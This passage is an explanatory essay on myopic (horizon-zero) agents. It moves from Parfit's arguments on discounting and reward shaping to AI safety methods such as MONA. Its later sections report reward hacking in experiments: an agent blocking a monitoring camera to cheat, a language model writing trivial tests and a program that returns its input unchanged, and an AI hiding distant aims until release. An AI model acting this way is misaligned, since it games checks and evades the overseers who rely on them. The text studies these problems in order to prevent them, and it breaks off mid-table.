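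Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about your distant future because you are less connected to the person who will live it, as Ahmed (2018) explains in *Rationality and Future Discounting*. If you see a red car in the morning and remember it in the afternoon, the memory directly connects you at those two times. Lasting beliefs, intentions and character traits are connections too. Many of these connections disappear over the years.

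Suppose half of your connections each have a 90% chance of surviving any given year, and the other half a 50% chance. About 70% of them will remain after one year and 17% after ten, but 99.9% will remain after a day. If your concern for your future followed these numbers, you would care almost as much about tomorrow as about today, but much less about your life ten years from now. For this argument to justify a horizon of zero, every connection would have to break between one step and the next.

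Even the milder conclusion faces objections. Brink notes that giving up an addiction can change a person profoundly. If a weaker connection to your future self meant less reason to care about it, an addict would have less reason to recover, even though recovery is the sort of thing self-interest recommends. Brink also argues that a person survives through a series of overlapping connections, so distant years can belong to your life as fully as next week does, even if few direct connections reach that far.

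Podgorski adds a case in which discounting by connection gives a strange answer. Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will suppress his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Jekyll is only weakly connected to the man he will be on the pill, so a steep enough discount would favour the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation.

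Even if an agent's reasons come only from its *present* aims, it can have reasons to act for the future, because present aims can concern distant events. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years. He fears that he will have lost his ideals by then, so he signs a document now that will give the land to the peasants. He is acting on a present aim about what will happen years later. On this view, a horizon of zero is rational only for an agent that has no present aim beyond its immediate reward. The view provides no way to judge whether that aim is reasonable.

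Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that people who see no reason to provide for their future fail to recognise the present as just one time among others. Brink defends temporal neutrality on the ground that the person who makes a sacrifice now is the same person who benefits later, so the benefit compensates for the sacrifice. When one person is sacrificed for another, the person who loses may not be compensated.

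Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, agrees with Brink's conclusion but finds this argument circular. A later benefit of 10 makes up for a present loss of 5 only if later benefits count enough, which is what the two sides disagree about. If they count for nothing, no later benefit is large enough. Dorsey also suggests that we may have closer bonds with our nearer selves, as we do with our friends, and that these could justify some favouritism. Podgorski doubts this because many of the usual grounds for favouring friends, such as gratitude or shared experiences, don't distinguish next week's self from next year's.

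Brink has a better argument against treating each moment as a separate self. A self that existed only for an instant couldn't carry out a project or benefit from anything it did. So the self that acts must last for some time, and any limit short of a whole life seems arbitrary.

A horizon-zero agent cares only about reward in the current step, so how far ahead it cares depends on how often it makes decisions. If the horizon-zero building firm switches from yearly to monthly decisions, it stops caring in January about February's profits, even though they will go to the same owners as before. Deciding more often does not seem to change whether the firm has reason to care about February. A defender of the firm can say that it just has those preferences, but can't plausibly say that February's profits belong to somebody else.

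### Exploiting a horizon-zero agent

Some philosophers and economists try to avoid these disputes by showing that an agent's preferences would lead it to disaster. Suppose a lender offers a horizon-zero agent 1 unit of reward now in return for 3 at the next step, and repeats the offer for ten steps in a row. Any earlier debt is due whether or not the agent borrows again, so accepting always adds 1 to its current reward.

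| Step | New loan | Repayment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 10, each | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 11 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The agent accepts every time and ends with a total of 1 − 18 − 3 = −20. If it had refused every time, it would have had 0.

This doesn't show that the agent is irrational, because it loses nothing by its own standard. A total of −20 is a bad result only if the total matters, and the agent's standard counts only immediate reward. Parfit likewise argues that we can't assume, against Proximus, that what matters is how good or bad something is for a person over their whole life, because Proximus denies this.

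The agent's own later judgements are a more awkward criticism. At ten of the eleven steps, from the second onward, it has to repay 3 and would be better off, by its standard at that moment, if it had refused the previous loan. But these judgements come too late to undo the loan, and the agent gave them no weight when it borrowed.

Ahmed describes a stronger kind of exploitation that doesn't depend on adding up rewards. In the example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. On Tuesday, with both days closer, she values it at only 0.2.

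| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, because she values those 30 at 30 × 0.8 = 24. On Tuesday, she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday, because she now values those 40 at only 40 × 0.2 = 8. Both trades look good to her when she makes them, but together they leave her with 50 units on each day instead of 60. Anyone who gives either day any weight must agree that this is worse.

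Alice can be exploited in this way because her view of a one-day delay changes as the delay gets closer. Under exponential discounting, her view would never change, because each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same γ. Discounting by psychological connection lacks this protection. In the example with two kinds of connection, waiting from now until next year reduces your concern by 30%, but waiting from year ten to year eleven reduces it by only about 10%, because the connections left after ten years are mostly durable ones. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit.

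The horizon-zero agent is mostly safe from what happened to Alice. If there is no chance involved and one action always has a higher immediate reward than the others, the agent gets a larger reward than it would on any alternative course at the first step where the two differ. So no alternative can be at least as good at every step. The borrower, for instance, was better off by 1 at the first step than if it had refused.

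Ties are an exception. On Monday and Tuesday, a horizon-zero agent has no preference about what happens on Wednesday or Thursday, so it might accept both of Alice's trades and end up with 50 on each day. It can avoid this, without reducing its immediate reward, by breaking ties in favour of the next reward, then the one after that, and so on. It would then refuse Monday's trade and accept Tuesday's, getting 70 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. The total is lower than under the original plan, but Wednesday's reward is higher.

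Alice's change of mind is a *preference reversal*. In Greene's example, someone prefers one cookie today to two tomorrow, but two cookies in eight days to one in seven. The weights D(t) = 1/(1 + 1.5t), with t in days, produce this pattern. Two cookies tomorrow count as 2/2.5 = 0.8, less than the 1 for one cookie today. Two cookies in eight days count as 2/13 = 0.15, more than the 1/11.5 = 0.09 for one cookie in seven days.

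These weights have the same form as those of Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent, so poor foresight can also cause a reversal. People who know they will be impatient next week may want to bind themselves to wait for the second cookie, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent doesn't want to bind itself, because it expects to have better information next week.

| Agent | Reverses its preferences | May want to bind itself | Becomes more patient with better forecasts |
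|---|---|---|---|
| gives later rewards no weight | no | no | no |
| discounts as above and knows it | yes | yes | no |
| patient, with noisy forecasts | yes | no | yes |

A horizon-zero agent takes the one cookie today and has no preference yet about next week's cookies. It wouldn't give up any reward now to bind itself, since the benefit would come later. Greene makes a similar comparison between two people who fail to exercise in the morning. The one whose preferences reverse sets an alarm and then ignores it, while the exponential discounter never sets one.

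Many economists accept exponential discounting as rational because it is consistent over time. A horizon-zero agent that breaks ties consistently passes the same test, although it would give up any later reward, however large, for the smallest immediate one. Greene argues that the test is misplaced, because if two people may discount at different rates, it is unclear why one person may not use different rates at different times. Anyone who thinks the horizon-zero agent is irrational therefore has to criticise its preferences, and defend the premises about timing and ownership against those who think basic preferences can't be criticised.

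## How foresight can sit in the reward instead of the agent

A horizon-zero robot waits on a low battery because recharging earns nothing on the current step. Its designer can change this without making the robot look any further ahead, by changing the rewards. Write q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

A\*(s, a) = q\*(s, a) − v\*(s),

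which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. At γ = 0.9, the robot's values of 20.69 for a high battery and 18.62 for a low one give these numbers:

| Battery | Action | Original reward | Value of the action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 3 | 20.69 | 0 |
| high | wait | 1 | 19.62 | −1.07 |
| low | search | 0 | 17.69 | −0.93 |
| low | wait | 1 | 17.76 | −0.86 |
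| low | recharge | 0 | 18.62 | 0 |

If the designer uses the last column as the reward function, a horizon-zero robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one. This is the best policy for the original rewards at γ = 0.9. The robot still gives no weight to later steps, and it recharges because 0 is more than −0.86.

A far-sighted robot with these new rewards does the same, whatever its γ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove this for any reward function whose largest value in every state is 0. No return can be higher than 0, and an agent gets 0 by taking the action with the highest immediate reward at every step. Every state therefore has the same value, 0, so looking ahead doesn't change which action is best.

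The designer still had to look ahead, solving the Bellman equation for the robot's transition probabilities to fill in the last column. Those numbers are right only while the probabilities hold. If the charger breaks, the best way to collect cans is to search at every step. But the horizon-zero robot keeps recharging a battery that never fills, because recharging still earns 0 and every other action on a low battery earns less. A far-sighted robot with the same rewards also gets stuck, since it can't do better than 0. The designer would have to calculate new advantages.

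### Reward shaping

Designers often guide a learning program with extra rewards, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a program that learned to steer a bicycle and was rewarded for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting rewards indefinitely without arriving.

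Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, the state's *potential*, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions almost all cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

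The agent can't change the potential of its starting state, so the extra rewards shift the value of every policy by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. With such rewards, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away from the destination as it gained by riding towards it. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

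The advantages are what the original rewards become after shaping with Φ = v\*, because

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v\*(s′) − v\*(s) = q\*(s, a) − v\*(s).

The guarantee covers agents that discount with the same γ that appears in F. A horizon-zero agent doesn't, so shaping can change its choices, and the right potential improves them.

The potential doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the designer guesses that a high battery is worth d more than a low one, and sets Φ(low) = 0 and Φ(high) = d. On a low battery, recharging earns 0.9d, searching earns 0.45d and waiting earns 1, so a horizon-zero robot recharges if d is above 1.11. On a high battery, searching earns 3 − 0.55d and waiting earns 1 − 0.1d, so the robot searches if d is below 4.44. The true difference is 2.07, but any guess between 1.11 and 4.44 produces the best policy.

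The designer can also put the foresight into the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a program that learns the values of actions from experience makes the same updates throughout learning whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with estimates based on the potential.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the horizon

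A horizon-zero robot with advantages as rewards also recharges, so we can't tell just from seeing a robot recharge whether it plans ahead. A designer can do something similar for any policy by giving +1 for every action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action, as we saw with the reward hypothesis. Following the policy then earns the largest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal for every γ below 1, including 0.

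The opposite inference also fails. A robot with γ = 0.9 may wait on a low battery because the alternatives are worth less. If recharging had a reward of −3 and a rescue −5, waiting forever would be worth 10, compared with 9.27 for recharging once before returning to this policy and 9.64 for searching once before returning to it. The robot would therefore behave just like a horizon-zero robot with the original rewards.

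A better test is to keep r(s, a) fixed, change the transition probabilities and see whether the agent's choices change. A horizon-zero agent has no reason to change them, because its choices depend only on r(s, a). If the robot knows that its charger has broken and switches from recharging to searching, it must give some weight to later steps. If it doesn't switch, the result is harder to interpret:

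| Rewards | γ | Low battery, charger works | Low battery, charger broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.9 | recharge | search |
| original | 0 | wait | wait |
| advantages | 0.9 | recharge | recharge |
| advantages | 0 | recharge | recharge |

The last two robots behave identically even though they have different horizons. An observer can use the test to distinguish horizons only if the rewards make behaviour depend on the horizon, so the observer has to know the rewards or set them.

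An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't be sure that they stayed fixed. The state could include whether the charger works, and a horizon-zero robot could have one set of advantages for a working charger and another for a broken one. It would then change its behaviour exactly when a planner would. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that there is no unique way to divide a policy into a reward function and a method of planning. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem. Neither does preferring simple explanations, because some wrong explanations that would lead to very bad decisions are about as simple as the true one. The observer therefore has to assume something about what the agent wants.

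### Estimating the discount factor

With suitable assumptions, an observer can estimate γ from an agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever subtracts g from the agent's immediate reward and brings a prize worth W with probability p. The observer knows neither g nor W. The agent pulls the lever when pW > g if the prize arrives on the same step, or when pγW > g if it arrives on the next step.

Suppose the agent starts pulling once the chance of winning reaches 20% for an immediate prize and 40% for a delayed one. Then 0.2W = g = 0.4γW, so γ = 0.5. This assumes that the prize itself is worth the same on both dates and that the agent maximises expected discounted reward.

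If the agent refuses even a guaranteed prize on the next step, then γW is at most g, which is 0.2W, so γ is at most 0.2. If the prize were so large that the agent would accept a 1% chance of getting it immediately, the same refusal would show that γ is at most 0.01. No finite number of such tests can show that γ is exactly 0.

Even an observer who knows the horizon may not be able to work out the rewards. For example, adding 100 to every reward a horizon-zero robot gets when its battery is low doesn't affect its choices, because it never compares rewards in different states. But a robot with γ = 0.9 and these new rewards would try to keep its battery low. Watching the horizon-zero robot therefore doesn't show what a far-sighted robot with the same rewards should do.

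*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves a related result for agents that don't discount by a constant γ, such as those that count rewards in the next few steps fully and ignore later ones. Even unlimited observation of such an agent may not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy.

### Counting the future twice

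Values work well as rewards for a horizon-zero agent but can mislead an agent that plans. Suppose an agent can take a prize of 10, which ends the task, or wait one step, receive a reward of 0, and have the same choice again. At γ = 0.9, taking the prize has a value of 10 and waiting has a value of 9.

| Used as the reward | Take the prize | Wait one step | Return from waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
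| original rewards | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| values | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| advantages | 0 | −1 | −10 |

When values are used as rewards, a horizon-zero agent takes the prize because taking it gives 10 and waiting gives 9. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits forever. It gets 9 at every step because the prize is still available, so adding up its rewards counts the same prize repeatedly. Advantages avoid this because they subtract the value of the state, so the agent earns nothing just for being in a good position.

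Marklund and colleagues show that mixing a little value into the reward can be enough to cause this problem. Their example has three states. In the *common state*, the agent can try to move on, but each attempt has only a small probability ε of success. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where each step has a reward of −1 and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent's owner wants the highest average reward per step.

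With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 steps to complete a round and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 19.8 and the instrumental goal 18.6. These values are close because leaving the common state takes most of the steps in a round.

If the reward function is a mixture of 93% reward and 7% value, the reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to 0.37, while an agent that keeps going round averages 0.20. An agent that plans with the mixed rewards therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

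A horizon-zero agent could use the values safely here if it received them as rewards for arriving in a state. At the instrumental goal, it would move on, because moving on would earn 19.8 and staying would earn 18.6.

The three-state example is dangerous for a planner because the agent can't return to the highly rewarded state often and can remain in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues find both features in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end these rewards, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Their proof covers only the three-state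 example, and they don't expect learned rewards in practice to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### What people's choices express

Value can get into a reward function when a program learns the rewards from people. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the program looks for rewards that explain such choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three theories of how people score a clip. Here are the scores for two clips of the can-collecting robot on a low battery, with γ = 0.9:

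| What the person adds up | Robot waits | Robot recharges |
|---|---|---|
| rewards in the clip | 1 | 0 |
| advantages in the clip | −0.86 | 0 |
| rewards in the clip, plus the discounted value of the final state | 17.76 | 18.62 |

A person who wants cans and understands the robot would probably choose the clip where it recharges over the one where it waits. But the usual method assumes that people add up only the rewards in each clip, so the program assigns recharging a higher immediate reward than waiting, which makes the person's foresight part of the learned reward.

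The second and third theories agree about these two clips but differ when clips start in different states. Searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one both have an advantage of 0, so someone who adds up advantages is indifferent between them, while someone who includes the value of the final state prefers searching, by 20.69 to 18.62.

If people add up advantages, the usual method learns those advantages but uses them as rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that this does surprisingly little harm, because exact advantages lead to the right policy at any γ. If people include the value of the final state, the result can be much worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps from the same state, and the learned reward depends only on the state, that reward can be the value function itself. In the three-state example, an agent that plans with this function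 as its reward stays at the instrumental goal.

People can also be wrong about what will happen next. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to a treasure. They will prefer clips where it drives into the left-hand wall. A program that assumes their beliefs are correct may infer that they want the robot at the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy instead fit a reward function and a separate value function, which can absorb the mistaken belief. They tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, though only one believed in such shortcuts. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from about 15,000 comparisons by either person. The simulated people followed the third theory exactly, so the test doesn't show that real people do.

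Learned advantages are never exact, and small errors affect a planner more than a horizon-zero agent. If all clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step explains the choices between them equally well. This doesn't change which action a horizon-zero agent takes. But it can raise a loop's total reward from 0 to a positive number, and a planner that doesn't discount will then repeat that loop forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the planner finishes even when it should carry on.

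In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared planners with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

These findings may help explain why an apparently short-sighted way of training chatbots worked. The developers of early versions of ChatGPT and similar systems learned a reward function from people's comparisons of replies, then trained the model to maximise the reward for each reply separately. This amounts to setting γ = 0 even though the conversation continues, a choice Knox and colleagues call unexplained. But if people preferred replies that were good for the rest of the conversation, the learned rewards were approximate advantages, and maximising them one reply at a time was reasonable. Some proposals for safer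 AI training deliberately use an overseer's foresight in this way.

### Positive circuits

People can also reward an agent directly while they watch it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that researchers who trained agents this way usually chose lower discount factors than normal, some as low as 0. They suspected this was because trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly.

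Generous rewards can create what Knox and Stone call *positive circuits*, loops that an agent can repeat for a positive total reward. If reaching the goal ends the task, it also ends the rewards, so an agent with γ = 1 prefers to repeat such a loop forever. Discounting a little may not prevent this, because at γ = 0.99 a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

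The first test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with reward functions learned from 19 trainers. With γ = 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the trainers had trained horizon-zero agents, and might have given different rewards to an agent that planned.

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) therefore also reports an experiment in which people trained agents that had different discount factors from the start. The trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 to teach a simulated robot a 19-step route through a small grid. The higher γ was, the less often the robot learned to reach the goal. Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 contained a positive circuit.

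Lowering γ is one solution. Another is to send the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal, so it can keep earning rewards. The task then never ends, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, and being generous overall does no harm. When Knox and Stone made this change, robots with γ = 0.99 learned about as well as horizon-zero ones.

This solution required thorough planning. A robot that updated its values mostly for nearby squares took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for one that updated every square equally. The likely reason is that familiar squares had gained value from the trainer's positive rewards while distant squares still had their initial value of 0, so the robot stayed among the familiar ones.

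Knox and Stone then changed the transitions but not the goal. They put an obstacle on the route the robots had learned, two squares before the goal, so the robots had to find a detour. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots reached the goal, and with γ = 0.9, 1 of 14 did. None did with γ = 0 or 0.7. A horizon-zero robot can only take the step its trainer's rewards favour in each square, and those rewards came from teaching the old route. Ten robots failed at γ = 0.99, possibly because their trainers had also rewarded the correct steps more than reaching the goal.

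## Short-sighted training as a safeguard in AI systems

Knox and Stone's horizon-zero robots couldn't find a detour that nobody had rewarded. Some AI safety researchers would accept this weakness because an agent that ignores future reward has no reason to give up reward now to prepare a way of cheating later.

Designers can rarely write a reward function that captures exactly what they want, so an agent may get a high reward through behaviour they would reject. This is called *reward hacking*. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, two or more steps earn a high reward only in combination, such as covering a security camera and then doing what the camera would have caught. A horizon-zero agent has no reason to cover the camera, because doing so earns no immediate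 reward.

Designers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward function once they notice it. This doesn't help if nobody notices, and an agent that plans over many steps has more opportunities to interfere with whatever people use to monitor it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an early version of the safeguard. The agent makes a new plan at every step, using a model of the world that ends after N steps, even though it will keep acting indefinitely in the real world. Holtman sees three advantages. The agent never works to gain abilities that would be useful only after more than N steps, so people can more easily foresee where its actions might lead. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

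The drawback is that the agent also ignores harmless later rewards. With a short enough horizon, the can-collecting robot would never recharge.

### Adding an overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues try to keep the protection and restore the foresight. Their method is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises only the reward for the current step, but this reward has two parts:

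π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ].

The first part, rᴵ, is the ordinary immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, and may take weeks over a judgement. But it has to predict whether the action will be useful without seeing what the action leads to.

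If the approval equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, the agent follows the best policy. An overseer with less foresight can still train an agent that does better than the overseer would. Suppose the can-collecting robot's overseer would wait forever on a low battery, and bases its approval on the values of that policy. Maximising immediate reward plus approval then amounts to one round of policy iteration, so the robot recharges, as it did when policy iteration started from the horizon-zero policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is never worse than the overseer's, as long as the approval gives the values of the overseer's policy correctly.

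### What the agent has a reason to control

The main theorem about MONA uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the agent's action aᵢ to the state sᵢ it produces, from that state to the next state sᵢ₊₁, and so on. Each state also has an arrow to the reward for that step. The agent has a *control incentive* on a variable in the diagram if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward it is maximising.

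| Control incentive on | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| the state the action produces | yes | yes |
| the reward for this step, including any approval | yes | yes |
| later states | yes | no |
| later rewards | yes | no |

The proof consists of following the arrows in the diagram. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the sum of all rewards, so a path such as aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢ₊₁ ends at a reward included in that sum. With MONA, the agent maximises only the reward and approval for step i. The action still affects sᵢ₊₁, but no arrow leads from there to either of them.

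An agent trained with MONA therefore has no incentive to cover the camera for the sake of what it could do afterwards. But it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, because approval for that action is part of what it maximises.

### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then wrote a program. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

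The experiment compared ordinary training with MONA, using ten runs of each. In ordinary training, the program's score also affected how the model learned to write tests. With MONA, the model learned each step only from that step's score. Both methods used the same scoring rules.

Suppose that correct tests earn 0.1, whether they are varied or trivial, and that the model's program would pass 70% of varied tests and all trivial ones. If we leave out the length penalty, the two methods reward the choice of tests as follows:

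| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| varied | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| trivial | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

The models learned to exploit this. With ordinary training, they earned higher scores but wrote worse programs, as the researchers found by running the programs on good tests they had kept back. For example, after about 500 training steps, one model had to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the models repeated one test and wrote programs that always returned the same answer. For the sorting task, a model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

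MONA removed the reward for writing trivial tests but didn't reward varied ones, because the scoring ignored coverage. The models trained with MONA probably wrote reasonable tests because Gemini already tended to. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can leave a model's good behaviour intact, but it is weaker evidence that MONA would correct bad behaviour.

### The blocked camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, tests MONA on a longer task. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

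Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20. The intended solution then returns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the trick returns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises its return blocks the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how much each state would be worth to an agent that lost a point for a second box instead of gaining one. They then varied the number of steps over which the trained agent maximised its reward. When the approval was accurate and the horizon covered only the present step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

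Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. Even with large errors, though, an agent with a suitable longer horizon performed well without cheating. Longer horizons were also safe when the agent needed several boxes to cover the camera, since the trick then took more steps. Choosing a safe horizon this way is hard in practice, because a designer who doesn't know the trick can't know how many steps it takes.

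To test whether MONA can also remove a habit of cheating, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. At least in this small world, then, MONA can both undo cheating and keep an agent from discovering it.

In this experiment the approval came from a calculation with the right answer built in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best result with two results from the original experiment.

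| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data the original team released, so they confirm what the team's runs found without repeating those runs. The last column comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, instead of about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The 0.0% in the last column is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and the 11.9% is equally weak evidence that it makes agents useless.

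Ordinary training does not always lead to cheating when nobody has designed the task to make cheating easy. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, but ended up competing normally, as they did with MONA.

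### What MONA does not prevent

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with other methods that help people evaluate single actions.

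A second drawback is that the system may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who later considered it brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, rejecting such a move has no benefit, because the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want. If the reward function has a flaw, however, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

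Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring, and proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't check. They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, since an agent might learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor instead of changing it.

The protection also disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens after the action. Suppose the overseer waits until the end of the episode and sets the approval to the discounted sum of the later rewards, γGₜ₊₁. The agent's reward for the current step is then

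Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ = Gₜ,

which is the full return. Training on one step at a time then gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, including the incentive to cheat over several steps.

Less extreme versions can fail too. In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA stopped a model from using forbidden information when approval was based on a rater's judgement, but not when it was based on letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. Better forecasts may not help either. If an overseer bases its approval on a prediction market, traders who foresee that a trick will succeed will correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without knowing it is a trick.

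### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

The theorem about control incentives describes an agent that maximises the MONA objective. Training on that objective may not produce such an agent, because training adjusts a model until its behaviour earns a high reward, and models with very different aims can behave in the same way. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, in which only immediate reward counts, from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent itself reasons only about the present, because the first doesn't guarantee the second.

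An AI might want something years in the future and expect its developers to release it only if it does well in training. It would then maximise its reward at every step, just like an AI that wanted only reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls this "instrumental reward-seeking". As long as the two AIs behave identically, they earn the same rewards, so training on those rewards can't favour one over the other.

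There is an argument that training might still favour the short-sighted AI. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research of the motives that training could produce, notes that the far-sighted AI needs an extra step of reasoning, from its distant aim to the conclusion that it should earn reward now. If this step never changes what the AI does in training, it may disappear or never develop.

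Redwood Research also thinks MONA favours AIs that care only about the reward credited to their current action over those that care about reward across the whole episode. But it doesn't expect MONA to produce such AIs reliably, because a mixture of other motives could lead to the same behaviour.

### The button

Even an agent that cares only about its present reward may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with an agent that is meant to care only about the current *episode*, or complete run of a task. Pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, while not pressing it gives 0 in both.

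A far-sighted agent refrains from pressing if it gives the next episode a weight above 0.1, because the later loss then outweighs the reward of 1. An agent that gives the next episode no weight presses. In this example the designers want the agent to press, because refraining means giving up reward now for reward later, as an AI would if it hid its aims until its developers released it.

Now suppose that the same program acts in every episode and knows this. It can reason that its predecessor faced the same choice with the same way of thinking, and so probably chose the same action. Its reward in the current episode depends on both choices:

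| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| press now | −9 | 1 |
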